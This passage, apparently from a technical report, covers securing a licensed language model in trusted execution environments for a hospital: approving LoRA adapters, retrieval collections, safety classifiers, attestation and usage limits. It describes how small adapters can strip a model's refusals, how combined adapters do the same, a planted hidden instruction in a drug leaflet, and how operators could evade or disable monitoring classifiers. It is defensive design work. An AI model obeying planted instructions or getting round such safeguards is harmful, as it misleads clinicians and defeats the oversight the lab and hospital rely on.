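This arrangement does little against abuse by the hospital's own staff, because the hospital could refuse to open the log. A safety classifier inside the TEE could send the lab a limited report instead.

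#### Testing the ways out

The lab and hospital can test the finished service by sending it a record for an invented patient with an unusual name, then searching every log, trace, metric and crash report outside the TEE for that name. They should also cause errors on purpose, for example by sending a malformed record, filling the memory and crashing the serving code, because accidental logging often happens when something fails. The test finds plain copies of the prompt but would miss a copy that malicious code had encoded.

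#### Emergencies

Many companies keep emergency access, often called break-glass access, for failures that engineers can't diagnose from the permitted records. NVIDIA allows the operator to restart, move or replace the failed service, but not to obtain unencrypted keys or an interactive session that bypasses the model provider's protections. If the cloud company's engineers start an image with a shell, it gets no production keys until someone has reviewed and approved its measurement.

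The engineers can still look for the fault by running the image with the shell on a public model and invented patient records. Meanwhile, the hospital may have to write its letters by hand. The parties should therefore agree in advance how long an outage the hospital can accept and who can review a repair at night.

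## Adapters, fine-tuned variants and document collections loaded at runtime

The approved settings file contains the line `adapters=none`. Suppose the hospital now wants the model to write letters in its house style, and has 5,000 old discharge letters to train an adapter on. It also wants the model to consult its treatment guidelines, which staff revise every day. The adapter and the guidelines would both reach the machine after boot and change the model's answers without changing the root hash of the lab's weights.

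### How LoRA changes a model

A language model consists mainly of large matrices of numbers. Full fine-tuning, which means training the whole model further on new examples, can change every number in them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each matrix W as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The adapted matrix is:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns and A has r rows and n columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r determines how many numbers are trained, and the constant α scales the adapter's effect.

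A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. A rank 16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, A and B, with 65,536 numbers each. Together they add 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 per cent of the original matrix. At the same rank, the share is smaller for larger matrices. If the lab's model has the same shape as some open models of its size, a rank 16 adapter for all its main matrices is about 0.4 GB, compared with 140 GB for the base model.

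The serving code can keep the base weights W and the adapter separate and add their outputs for each request. One copy of the base model can then serve many customers with different adapters.

The scale α/r usually comes from a small configuration file. Setting α to 0 switches the adapter off, and doubling it doubles the change to every matrix, so approval has to cover the scale as well as A and B.

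### Why so small a file can undo an approval

An adapter contains few numbers, but BA is the same size as W, so adding it can change all 16.8 million numbers in W. The low rank limits these changes to 16 independent directions, which is still enough to remove safety training. This may be because refusing harmful requests depends on something quite simple inside the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal states.

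Lee and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models refused at least 91 per cent of harmful test requests before this training and at most 6 per cent afterwards.

The researchers then tried fixing the layers where refusal seemed to arise. On one Llama model they fixed 18 of the 32 layers, and refusals still fell to 1 per cent or less, although a separate safety classifier rated somewhat fewer answers unsafe. The method worked better when only a few training examples were harmful. With 5 harmful examples in 100, the model still refused 74 to 92 per cent of the test requests, but with 15 it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. Fixing these layers could help a hospital whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but it would not stop somebody who chooses the data.

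Larger models are no safer, as far as anyone has tested. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on 64 harmful examples for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is the same size as the lab's model. With the adapter, the model scored 0.93 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. They tried 30 training configurations to find a harmful one, so the score is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve than to what a careless hospital would get.

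The evidence on harmless training data is mixed. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, warn that LoRA can weaken safety even when the training data is harmless, and Hossain and colleagues also measured an increase in harmfulness. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 per cent. When 5 per cent of the training examples were harmful, 94 to 96 per cent of attacks succeeded. The hospital has to test the adapted model because it can't predict the effect from its good intentions.

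The same is true of an adapter the hospital downloads. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares this to a software supply-chain attack, in which a user trusts a component that its publisher made carelessly or maliciously. A low rank does not guarantee that an adapter is safe either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports an experiment on a model with 32 billion weights in which lower-rank adapters caused more misbehaviour outside the subject of their training than higher-rank ones. The effect seems specific to that model.

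Refusals matter most to the lab, which doesn't want a stolen hospital password to give someone an unrestricted model. The hospital has to test for other problems, since an adapter trained on old letters might repeat a dose that doctors no longer recommend, or a former patient's name.

### Ways to approve an adapter

#### By exact hash

The lab and the hospital can test one adapter and put its hash and scale on the approved list. The machine then loads only that file.

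Each update requires new tests and a new approval, so if the hospital retrains its adapter every month, it needs 12 rounds of both a year. When the hash is in the settings file, each update also requires a restart with a new boot command line. Using a runtime register instead avoids the restart.

A new base model takes more work, because an adapter only fits the weights it was trained on. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, app developers could train adapters of about 160 MB for its on-device language model, but they had to train and evaluate a separate one for each version of the model. Apple has since told a developer in a forum thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that it no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems.

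#### By signature and base model

The approved list can instead contain the public key of the hospital's training team and the root hash of the base model. The team signs a package containing the adapter, its scale and the root hash of the base model the adapter was trained on. Measured code checks the signature and compares that root hash with the one for the weights it has loaded.

Without the base model's root hash, the cloud company could combine the adapter with another of the lab's models. If the matrices had the same shapes, the adapter would load without an error, and the combined model would produce answers nobody had tested. OpenSSF's signature format covers every file in a package, so the team can put the hash in a small file next to the adapter.

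This rule allows everything the team signs, including its mistakes. It also allows older adapters, unless the package has a version number and the machine enforces a minimum. An update requires a signature and whatever tests the team chooses to run, but no change to the approved list. The lab therefore relies on the team's judgement about tests the lab doesn't see. As OpenSSF notes, the people who train a model are generally not the people who deploy it, and deployers can't learn from a signature how careful the trainers were.

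#### By owner

The service can also accept any adapter that a customer supplies and use it only for that customer's requests. The hospital can then retrain as often as it likes without asking anyone. The hospital can encrypt the adapter so that only the TEE can read it, which is useful because a model trained on patient letters may have memorised parts of them.

This allows any adapter, including one that removes every refusal. A bad adapter affects only its owner's answers if measured code ties each adapter to the customer who supplied it. That code must also store the results of earlier prompts separately for each adapter, accept only file formats that contain no code, and limit the file's size. The lab gives up control over how the model behaves for that customer, so it may insist on a separate safety classifier that the adapter can't change.

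| Rule | What it lets through | What an update costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | One tested adapter | Tests and a new approval by both parties |
| Signer's key and base model's root hash | Anything the signer signs for that base model | A signature, and the signer's own tests |
| Owner's requests only | Anything the owner supplies | Nothing beyond training |

#### Closing the other routes

Whichever rule the parties choose, the serving program must not let anyone bypass it. vLLM's *Security* explains that the program loads adapters at runtime only if the operator sets both `--enable-lora` and `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING=True`. It warns that runtime loading is not secure and recommends allowing only trusted administrators to use it. In the hospital's service, the administrators work for the cloud company, so the measured request checker has to decide whether to load an adapter and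 block all other access to the loading command.

The service also has to block vLLM's `/update_weights` endpoint, which can change the base model's weights while the server is running. This endpoint doesn't require an API key, even if the operator has set one for ordinary requests. Anyone who could reach it could replace the approved weights after the machine had checked them.

Some serving software fetches adapters by address. NVIDIA's Dynamo can load them from a local file, Amazon-style cloud storage or Hugging Face without restarting the machines, and send each request to a machine with the right adapter. This is convenient for a service with hundreds of adapters. But the file behind an address can change, as with the movable tags in dstack, so the measured code must check the hash or signature of each adapter it fetches.

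The rules must also cover combinations of adapters. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that are harmless individually can remove a model's refusals when added together. Ten adapters allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, which is too many for most hospitals to test. The simplest solution is to allow one adapter per request and put any exception through the same approval process as a new adapter.

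### A working service with a private adapter

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (November 2026), by Li, Ma and Yan, describes a service that runs a public base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a single approved adapter. A client supplies text, the adapter's owner supplies the encrypted adapter, and a cloud operator supplies the machine. With the adapter, which has rank 16, the model extracts booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants.

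The client and the owner check the machine independently:

1. Each opens its own encrypted connection to the TEE and sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The TEE hashes the challenge together with the connection's public key, the session number, the party's role, the name of the program and the hash of the boot log. It puts the result in its attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature, the state of the platform and the boot measurements. It also recalculates the hash, using the public key of the connection it is actually on.
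4. Each party signs a message to prove its role, so that a client can't supply an adapter key and the owner can't read a client's answers.
5. The owner sends the adapter's key, and the client sends its text.

Either party can withhold its own secret without the other's agreement if it is dissatisfied. The TEE decrypts the adapter and checks its contents, the shapes of its matrices and its scale before using it.

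The checker rejected machines with altered software and all 18 attempts to alter the details in step 2. The researchers also replaced the base model's weights on disk just after the program had checked them. All 180 answers changed when the program opened the file again, but none changed when it used the in-memory copy it had already checked. Reading the file twice created this risk, which a read-only disk image also prevented.

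The researchers also tested whether the approved adapter affected the model's answers, a check that is rarer in work on attestation. They ran 48 requests three times in each of three settings, with the adapter on, with it off, and with its scale set to zero. Switching it on changed the answer in all 144 cases, while the other two settings always gave the same answers as each other. A matching hash would not have shown that the adapter was being used, since the program could load the right file and then ignore it.

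The service extracted every detail correctly in 60 per cent of 400 conversations. Its output was identical, token for token, to that of the same model called directly inside the TEE. The figure on an ordinary GPU was 62 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the adapter, the base model scored only 14.25 per cent, even with three worked examples in each prompt, so the adapter was worth protecting.

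The service took 0.94 per cent longer per request than a direct call, averaged over 12 boots. Both ran inside the TEE, so the figure doesn't include the time the TEE itself adds. The test also used a very small model, running on an ordinary processor and handling one request at a time. The researchers excluded attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar traces, and customers who imitate the model by collecting its answers.

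The main limitation for the hospital is that the service keeps one adapter for as long as it runs and rejects a second key that would replace it. The researchers leave updating adapters and letting several owners share one base model to future work. The hospital's service would also need another key release for the base model, because the lab's is secret, unlike Qwen's.

### Merged weights and full fine-tunes

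The lab can avoid loading an adapter at runtime by merging it, which means adding it to the base model once and saving the result. The merged model gives the same answers as the base model with the adapter loaded separately, apart from small rounding differences. But it is a new 140 GB package with a new root hash, so the old approval doesn't cover it.

Merging each adapter into the base model lets vLLM's adapter functions stay off, but the merged models need more space. If ten hospital departments each want their own version, ten merged models take 1.4 TB, while one base model with ten adapters takes about 144 GB.

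Anyone who has the base model and the adapter, and knows their hashes, can easily check a merged model's origin. They repeat the addition with the same rounding and packaging, then compare the result's root hash with the merged model's. If the hashes match, the merged model contains exactly that base model and that adapter.

Full fine-tuning is harder to check because small rounding differences on GPUs mean that repeating the training often gives slightly different weights. The approver usually has to rely on a statement from whoever did the training. That statement should contain the root hashes of the original and new models and a hash of the training data. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, can record a model's ancestry but don't verify it cryptographically. Sharif proposes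 a chain of signed evidence from the training data to the model's answers, but this is one person's proposal and not a standard.

Training the model inside a TEE would provide stronger evidence, because the attestation could link the hashes of the inputs and the training program to the hash of the result. The approver would still have to read the training program, for the same reasons as with serving code.

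Even perfect evidence of a model's ancestry tells an approver little about its behaviour. The models that Lee and colleagues damaged all came from well-known originals. An approver also cannot rely on comparing the old and new weights. The researchers found that removing the two strongest directions of change restored refusals on four models after a short, simple attack. But on a Llama model, ordinary changes to the training weakened this repair, and an attacker who spread the change over more directions defeated it. A detector for such cases missed most of them. The lab should therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, with its own entry on the approved list, and test it again. Evidence of ancestry helps the lab decide which tests to repeat and whose rights in the original model still apply.

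### Document collections that change every hour

Training is a poor way to teach a model facts that change often. Apple advises developers to try improving the prompt or giving the model access to outside sources before they train an adapter. The usual method for documents like the hospital's guidelines is retrieval. A program divides the documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things have similar lists. When a request arrives, the program finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the prompt.

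The retrieval program and the second model change rarely, so the lab can approve them by hash like other code and weights. They need approval because an altered version could rank an outdated guideline above the current one without changing either document.

When a document collection changes, a program can quickly calculate the new root hash because a hash tree lets it reuse most of the old hashes, but somebody still has to approve the result. A collection that changes every hour would require 8,760 approvals a year.

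Three things can go wrong with the collection. The cloud company could tamper with stored documents by altering them, deleting them or restoring old ones. Somebody could plant text that misleads the model, such as a false dose or a hidden instruction. And the service could leak passages from the hospital's documents into another customer's answers. The usual protections each deal with only some of this:

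| Protection | Tampering | Planted text | Leakage to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed snapshot | Detects any change | Helps only if someone reads the new documents before approving them | No protection |
| Approved writers | Detects altered documents, but not missing or outdated ones | Keeps out strangers, but not a writer's mistakes | No protection |
| Append-only record | Also detects missing and outdated documents, if the machine knows the latest entry | Doesn't prevent it, but shows who added the text | No protection |
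| Hospital's own key | Detects altered documents, with a suitable encryption method | Keeps out anyone without the key | Protects, as long as the code keeps customers apart |

Suppose that at 10:40 the hospital's pharmacy issues a new guideline lowering the maximum daily dose of a drug from 20 mg to 10 mg for patients with kidney disease. At 11:00, a doctor asks the model for a discharge letter.

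With hashed snapshots, the machine is still using the collection that the hospital approved at 6:00, so the letter gives the old limit of 20 mg, and later letters will too until somebody approves the next snapshot. If that happens each morning, the mistake can last almost a day. The hospital could have a program approve a snapshot every few minutes, but then no person reads the documents first, and the approval shows only that they came from the hospital's system. Snapshots suit collections that change a few times a year, such as a medical textbook.

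If the service accepts documents from approved writers, the measured settings list those writers' public keys, and the pharmacist signs the guideline. The machine checks the signature at 10:41 and adds the document to the collection, so the 11:00 letter can use the new limit. The cloud company can't change the limit in the signed document from 10 back to 20. But it could withhold the new guideline and keep supplying the old one, because the pharmacist's signature on the old one is still valid.

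An append-only record closes this gap. Each time the hospital adds a document, it writes an entry with the document's hash, the writer, the time and any document it replaces. Hashes link the entries, as in a runtime register, so nobody can remove or reorder them without changing the latest hash. Suppose the new guideline is entry 40,001. The machine can determine from that entry that the old guideline no longer applies. If the cloud company withholds the new document, the machine can detect that it is missing and refuse to answer questions about that drug.

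This works only if the machine has evidence that entry 40,001 exists. Otherwise, the cloud company could present yesterday's record, which ends at entry 39,987 and is internally consistent. The hospital's client can prevent this by sending the number and hash of the latest entry with each request. A similar check would expose an outdated copy of one of Tinfoil's customer disks.

None of these methods keeps the guideline secret. That may not matter for treatment guidelines, but a collection of patient records needs to be encrypted. The hospital can encrypt both the documents and the lists of numbers calculated from them, since those numbers can reveal a good deal about the text. It gives the TEE the key after checking the attestation, as it does before sending records. At 10:41 the hospital's system encrypts the new guideline and uploads it, and at 11:00 the machine decrypts it to answer the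 doctor. Another customer's request can't retrieve the guideline if the measured code uses the key only for the hospital's requests and keeps the decrypted passages out of any shared index or cache.

The encryption method has to detect changes as well as hide the contents. Even then, the cloud company could return an older encrypted copy of the whole collection, so the hospital still needs the record of entries. A single key also doesn't separate departments. If psychiatric notes and cardiology guidelines are in the same collection, a cardiologist's question might bring up a psychiatric note. The hospital can use a separate key for each department, or have measured code check who is asking before it searches.

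The methods work well together. The pharmacist signs the guideline, the hospital's system adds it to the record and encrypts it, and the machine checks the signature, the record entry and the encryption. The approved list contains the checking code and the keys of the people who may write documents, so it doesn't change when a document does.

Planted text remains the hardest problem, because an honest writer can add it unknowingly. Suppose the pharmacist copied part of the guideline from a manufacturer's leaflet, which contained a sentence in white letters on a white background telling the model to recommend the manufacturer's drug. The entry would still be in order and have a genuine signature made with the right key. The hospital can reduce the risk by stripping hidden text from new documents and having a second person approve those that affect doses. The service can also list under each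 draft letter the entry numbers of the passages it used. When someone discovers the sentence, the hospital can withdraw entry 40,001 and find every letter that relied on it.

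## Requiring safety classifiers and usage limits alongside licensed weights

A small adapter can remove most of a model's refusals, so a lab that lets the hospital bring its own adapters can't rely on the model's training to prevent misuse. The lab can add a safety classifier outside the model that estimates how likely each request and answer is to be harmful. Anthropic uses such classifiers to block a narrow class of harmful information under its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft of its models.

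On its own servers, a lab can see whether its safety classifier is on. A cloud company that hosts the lab's weights has a reason to leave it off, because the classifier uses GPU time and blocks requests from paying customers. Attestation lets the lab make the classifier a condition of the licence. The key broker releases the key that decrypts the weights only to a TEE whose measured software and settings include the approved classifier.

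The lab can attach usage limits, such as a list of permitted customers or an expiry date, in the same way. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* lists licensing logic, along with the weights and serving code, among the things a model provider needs to protect on a customer's machines.

### What the lab has to fix

The classifier's weights need a root hash like any other model package. Otherwise the cloud company could substitute a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.

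The hash doesn't settle when the service blocks a request, though. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the serving code compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the lab tests its classifier on 950 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones:

| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 931 | 5 |
| 0.5 to below 0.9 | 17 | 15 |
| 0.9 to below 0.99 | 2 | 20 |
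| 0.99 and above | 0 | 10 |

Two cloud companies load this classifier, and both copies have the same root hash. The first company blocks scores of 0.5 and above, which stops 45 of the 50 harmful requests and 19 of the harmless ones. The second blocks only scores of 0.99 and above. Its customers never complain about a blocked letter, but 40 of the 50 harmful requests get through. With a threshold of 1.1, the classifier would score every request and block none.

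The lab can tell the two services apart only if the attestation covers the threshold, for example through the line `classifier_threshold=0.5` in the measured settings file. The file should also specify which kinds of harm the classifier looks for, how much of a long record it reads, and its numerical precision, since rounding its weights could move scores across the threshold.

The classifier also has to be on the only path to and from the model. In the hospital's service, the measured request checker can send each request to the classifier and then to vLLM, and send the answer back through the classifier before encrypting it. vLLM must accept connections only from the request checker. Many services display an answer word by word as the model generates it, so a classifier that waits for the end would flag text the user has already read. The lab can hold back the whole answer until the classifier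 has checked it, which keeps the doctor waiting, or have the classifier check it in pieces and stop it partway. If the model can call outside services, the classifier has to check those calls too.

When the classifier crashes or takes too long, the code must either block the request or let it through. Letting it through gives the cloud company a way around the requirement, because the company can slow the classifier by limiting the virtual machine's processor time. Blocking is safer for the lab, but then a fault in the classifier stops the hospital's letters. Trail of Bits found that Meta's service started even when a required check had failed, so the lab should deliberately stop the classifier during testing to see how the code responds.

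Someone also has to be able to update the classifier as new kinds of misuse appear, probably more often than the main model. The lab could sign new versions itself and set a minimum version number, as with adapters. But a score of 0.5 from a new classifier may not mean what it did from the old one, so the lab should sign the weights and threshold together. An update could also block more of the hospital's legitimate work. If the hospital sends 2,000 harmless requests a day and the share blocked rises from 2 to 4 per cent, it loses 80 letters a day instead of 40. It could insist on testing each version on its own letters first.

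### Evidence that the classifier ran

An attestation made at boot shows that the approved classifier was on the machine, but a user may want evidence about a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that provides this evidence, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A measured, open-source wrapper program contains the safeguard. The developer's private AI agent loads later, and all its inputs, outputs and tool calls go through the wrapper. For each request, the TEE signs an attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response, so the user can check that the response came through the safeguard.

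The researchers changed a line of the safeguard's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Running in the TEE made the safeguards and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The TEE machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because it had to keep the whole system in memory. The hospital's service already runs in a TEE, so it wouldn't face that increase.

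The experiment's content safeguard used a public classifier, Llama Guard 3, running on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation shows that the measured code called the service, but it can't show which weights the service used to answer. The lab can avoid this gap by running its classifier inside the TEE.

This kind of evidence is more useful if different companies' checkers can read it. In June 2026, OPAQUE, which also developed the Weight Custody Manifest, introduced a proposed common format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). TRACE produces a signed record of how an AI agent or other confidential program ran. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop the format, and OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August.

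The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains hashes of the model's weights, the policy files and the agent's tool calls, along with the hardware measurement, the sensitivity of the data and the attestation verifier's verdict. It also has an "enforcement mode" field, set to `enforce`. That field is useful because software can evaluate a policy without acting on the result. The record has no separate field for a classifier's threshold, so two services with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 would produce different policy hashes only if their operators had put the threshold in the policy files.

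OPAQUE (2026) claims that a TRACE record can prove which policies a system enforced. A policy hash alone can't prove this, because the measured code also has to apply the policy. The June release of TRACE was a developer preview whose format could still change. Developers downloaded the TRACE software about 135,000 times in ten weeks, but that doesn't show how many services produce records.

Attestation could also cover more of what happens after launch. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft for public review, would extend it to the integrity of running programs and to AI workloads. MITRE describes continuous runtime attestation as largely undefined so far.

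### Evidence that the classifier works

In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were safe. Each of these mistakes could come with a valid attestation. The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof that a safeguard ran as proof of safety, and add that a malicious developer may find ways around a safeguard whose code is public.

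A TEE can also help with the second claim if it runs the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which a model provider and an auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data into a TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes a result tied to the hashes of the model and the audit. The test data stay secret, so the provider can't tune the model to the questions. The lab could have its classifier tested this way, provided the result is also tied to the classifier's threshold.

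The result would be genuine, but it would cover only 1,000 requests. Catching 45 of 50 harmful requests is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent. The mix of requests matters even more. In the lab's test, 45 of the 64 requests that the classifier blocked were harmful. If the hospital sent 14,000 requests a week and only one was harmful, then at the same error rates the classifier would block about 280 harmless requests a week. Only about 1 in 300 blocked requests would be harmful.

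### Limits on customers, volume and time

AI companies already limit how customers use models on the companies' own servers. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists OpenAI's request limits for each organisation and project, Google's controls on which models a project may use, and spending limits that Anthropic's customers can set. A lab that hands its weights to a cloud company has to enforce its limits on a machine it doesn't control. A TEE can enforce some of them alone:

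| Limit in the licence | Can the TEE enforce it alone? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital may send requests | Yes, with the hospital's public key in the measured settings | An outside service, to learn that someone has stolen the hospital's key |
| Only certain machines may run the model | No | A key broker that checks each chip's identity |
| The model may run only in one country | No | Someone who knows where each chip is |
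| 100,000 requests a month | Only until the machine restarts | A protected counter or an outside service |
| The licence ends on 31 December | No | A trusted clock, or an outside service that renews the licence |

Under the first limit, the lab can restrict the model to the hospital and let the hospital decide which doctors use it. NVIDIA's architecture allows this because the data owner controls who may call the service.

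A TEE can't determine which country it is in. Network addresses don't help, because all its traffic passes through programs on the cloud company's host. Attestation can, however, identify the chip. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using TEEs to tie licensed weights to one device so that nobody can move them to another. The lab could combine such a rule with a list of chips that an inspector has seen in a particular data centre, though the inspector would have to return periodically to check that the chips are still there. Each replacement for a broken machine would also need approval.

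#### Counting requests

If the measured code keeps the monthly count in memory, the count returns to zero when the cloud company restarts the machine. If the code saves the count on an encrypted disk, the company can restore an earlier copy of the disk, as with Tinfoil's customer disks. The company could also run five machines that each count to 100,000 separately.

Chips could solve part of this with a counter that nobody can turn back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that securely store a count of the certificates they have issued. An inspector receives the signed count, along with a single-use number to prevent replay.

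The lab doesn't need a special counter if its key service grants requests in small allowances. When a machine starts, the service sends it the weights key with permission for 1,000 requests and subtracts them from the month's 100,000. The machine must get another allowance when those requests run out. The cloud company now loses the rest of a machine's allowance when the machine restarts, and five machines draw on the same total. Each machine can keep its count in memory, as long as the TEE prevents the host from restoring an earlier copy of that memory.

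#### Expiry and renewal

A virtual machine normally gets the date from its host, so the cloud company could keep the date at 30 December indefinitely. The key service can instead send a signed time in reply to a fresh challenge. Some processors also have a tick counter that the host can't slow down, which the measured code can use to work out the date from then on.

Renewal also protects the lab if the clock fails. The lab could grant permission for 24 hours or 1,000 requests, whichever comes first, after which the code erases the weights key. If the cloud company stopped the clock, it could run at most the requests remaining from that 1,000.

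Frequent renewal makes the hospital depend on the lab's key service. If the machine requests a new permission every 12 hours, when the old one still has 12 hours left, it can keep running through a 12-hour outage unless it reaches its usage limit first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs the weights. That is hard to combine with renewals twice a day, but the lab could run a separate renewal service that signs allowances and never holds the weights key.

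Proposals for regulating AI chips use the same mechanism on a larger scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that measure their own work and slow down or stop without a valid licence. The licence can be limited to one device, and the chip checks its signature against a public key stored in unchangeable memory. Intel already sells some processor features through licences. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a regulator or treaty body issues the licences and can halt AI development by refusing to renew them. The lab could likewise stop the hospital's work by refusing to renew its licence, so the hospital has good reason to agree with the lab in advance on the grounds for refusal.

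These limits don't apply to a decrypted copy of the weights that has left the TEE. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) therefore proposes a lock inside the model that makes it useless without authorisation, even when no hardware protects it. The paper presents the lock as an addition to TEEs.

### Reports of flagged use

If the classifier blocks requests without reporting them, the lab never learns that someone with a stolen hospital password tried 300 harmful requests in one night. But every report reveals something about the hospital's records. In NVIDIA's architecture, the model provider isn't trusted with operational logs, so the parties need an explicit rule for any report that goes to the lab.

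AI companies disagree about how much customer data they need to see. Anthropic requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considers it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. In such an attack, a question about a weakness in a company's software and a later one about remote access may each look harmless.

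OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) announces a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's systems or in OpenAI's storage under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text, for example to appeal. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

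OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers and did not say in the announcement whether those customers could use attestation to check what the system sends. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false alarms. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues for using attestation to support safeguards that don't need routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

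False alarms are a serious problem for a hospital. The classifier may flag a psychiatrist's letter about an overdose as a harmful request, and a report labelled "self-harm, severe" could reveal something about a patient even if it includes none of the letter's text. With eight categories and four levels of severity, a report carries up to five bits of information. A dishonest lab could exploit this by training the classifier to flag a particular patient's name, and the hospital probably couldn't discover that by examining the weights.

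The hospital can protect itself by receiving every alert in full, with the request that caused it, and looking for harmless letters that the classifier keeps flagging. Its security office should read these alerts, because the doctor who sent the request may be misusing the model.

A daily count may be enough for the lab. The classifier flags about 40 harmless requests on an ordinary day, and the thief's 300 harmful requests would add about 270 flags. Measured code could therefore alert the lab only when the day's total exceeds 100. This would reveal very little about any patient, but it would miss a single dangerous request. The parties could report requests in a few of the gravest categories individually.

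### The case for monitoring inside TEEs, and its gaps

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that preventing misuse doesn't require people to read users' conversations. She wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI development, but the views are her own. In her proposal, classifiers in a TEE screen all inputs, and a second private AI system decides what to do with flagged data. An auditor checks the attestations and code of both systems without seeing the data. For the hospital, the second system could separate the 40 false alarms from real misuse before anyone receives a report, but its mistakes would need an appeal process.

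She also thinks companies have a commercial reason to build most of this, because customers already want private AI services. The same audit could show that a government isn't using an AI service for surveillance.

She thinks the most likely failure is perhaps a gap in the measurement, like those the auditors found at WhatsApp. An attestation also covers only one virtual machine, not the whole chip or data centre, so the operator can start a second virtual machine with no monitoring, and the first can't detect it. She gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1 per cent of them, the hidden GPUs together perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in a little under four months.

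The second machine is a much smaller problem for the lab. The cloud company can start one without the classifier, but the key broker won't release the weights key to it, so it can run only other models. A regulator who wants to know about every model in the building needs more evidence. Gloria Z suggests measuring electricity use and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen computations, and testing without warning whether a GPU holds the declared weights. She says no settled design exists for combining these into a reliable total.

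Her doubts about the hardware apply to the lab and hospital too. The cloud company has physical access to the chips, and she considers some ways of extracting keys fairly easy for a determined state. Whoever controls a manufacturer's signing keys could also forge an attestation for a service whose classifier is switched off. She finds this dependence on manufacturers the hardest part to accept and hopes open chip designs will reduce it. Some commercial products already contain security chips with open designs, but outsiders can still do little to check how a factory made them.

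## Writing the approvals as a key-release rule, and withdrawing them

The lab has now made decisions about weights, serving code, settings, logs, adapters and a classifier. The key broker has to apply all of them whenever a machine starts, even if nobody at the lab is available, so the lab has to write them as one rule that a program can evaluate.

Suppose a machine requests the key to a set of weights w and presents attestation evidence e. The rule is:

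release the key only if genuine(e) and fresh(e) and (c, w, s) ∈ A and t < expiry(c, w, s)

Here c is the serving code, s is the settings file, A is the approved list and t is the current time. If any condition fails, the broker does not release the key.

- The hardware is genuine if the signature leads back to the manufacturer and the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate on the way. The lab can also require recent firmware, debugging turned off and a GPU in confidential mode.
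- The evidence is fresh if it contains the single-use challenge that the broker issued for this request.
- The broker identifies the code and settings from the measurements, and looks for both on the list together with the weights.
- Each entry on the list has an expiry date. The broker compares it with its own clock, which the cloud company can't turn back.

The broker can identify w from the request if each set of weights has its own key. But the machine could still load a different, unencrypted model, which needs no key, so the settings file also needs the root hash of the weights.

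The hospital's client can apply a rule of the same form before it sends records, using the hospital's own list.

### Twelve approvals and sixty services

Suppose the lab has approved three versions of the serving code, four sets of weights and five settings files. If the broker checks each part against a separate list, it will accept any combination of them, which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 different services. If the lab tested only six of these, the cloud company, which chooses the service to start, could start any of the 54 that the lab never tested.

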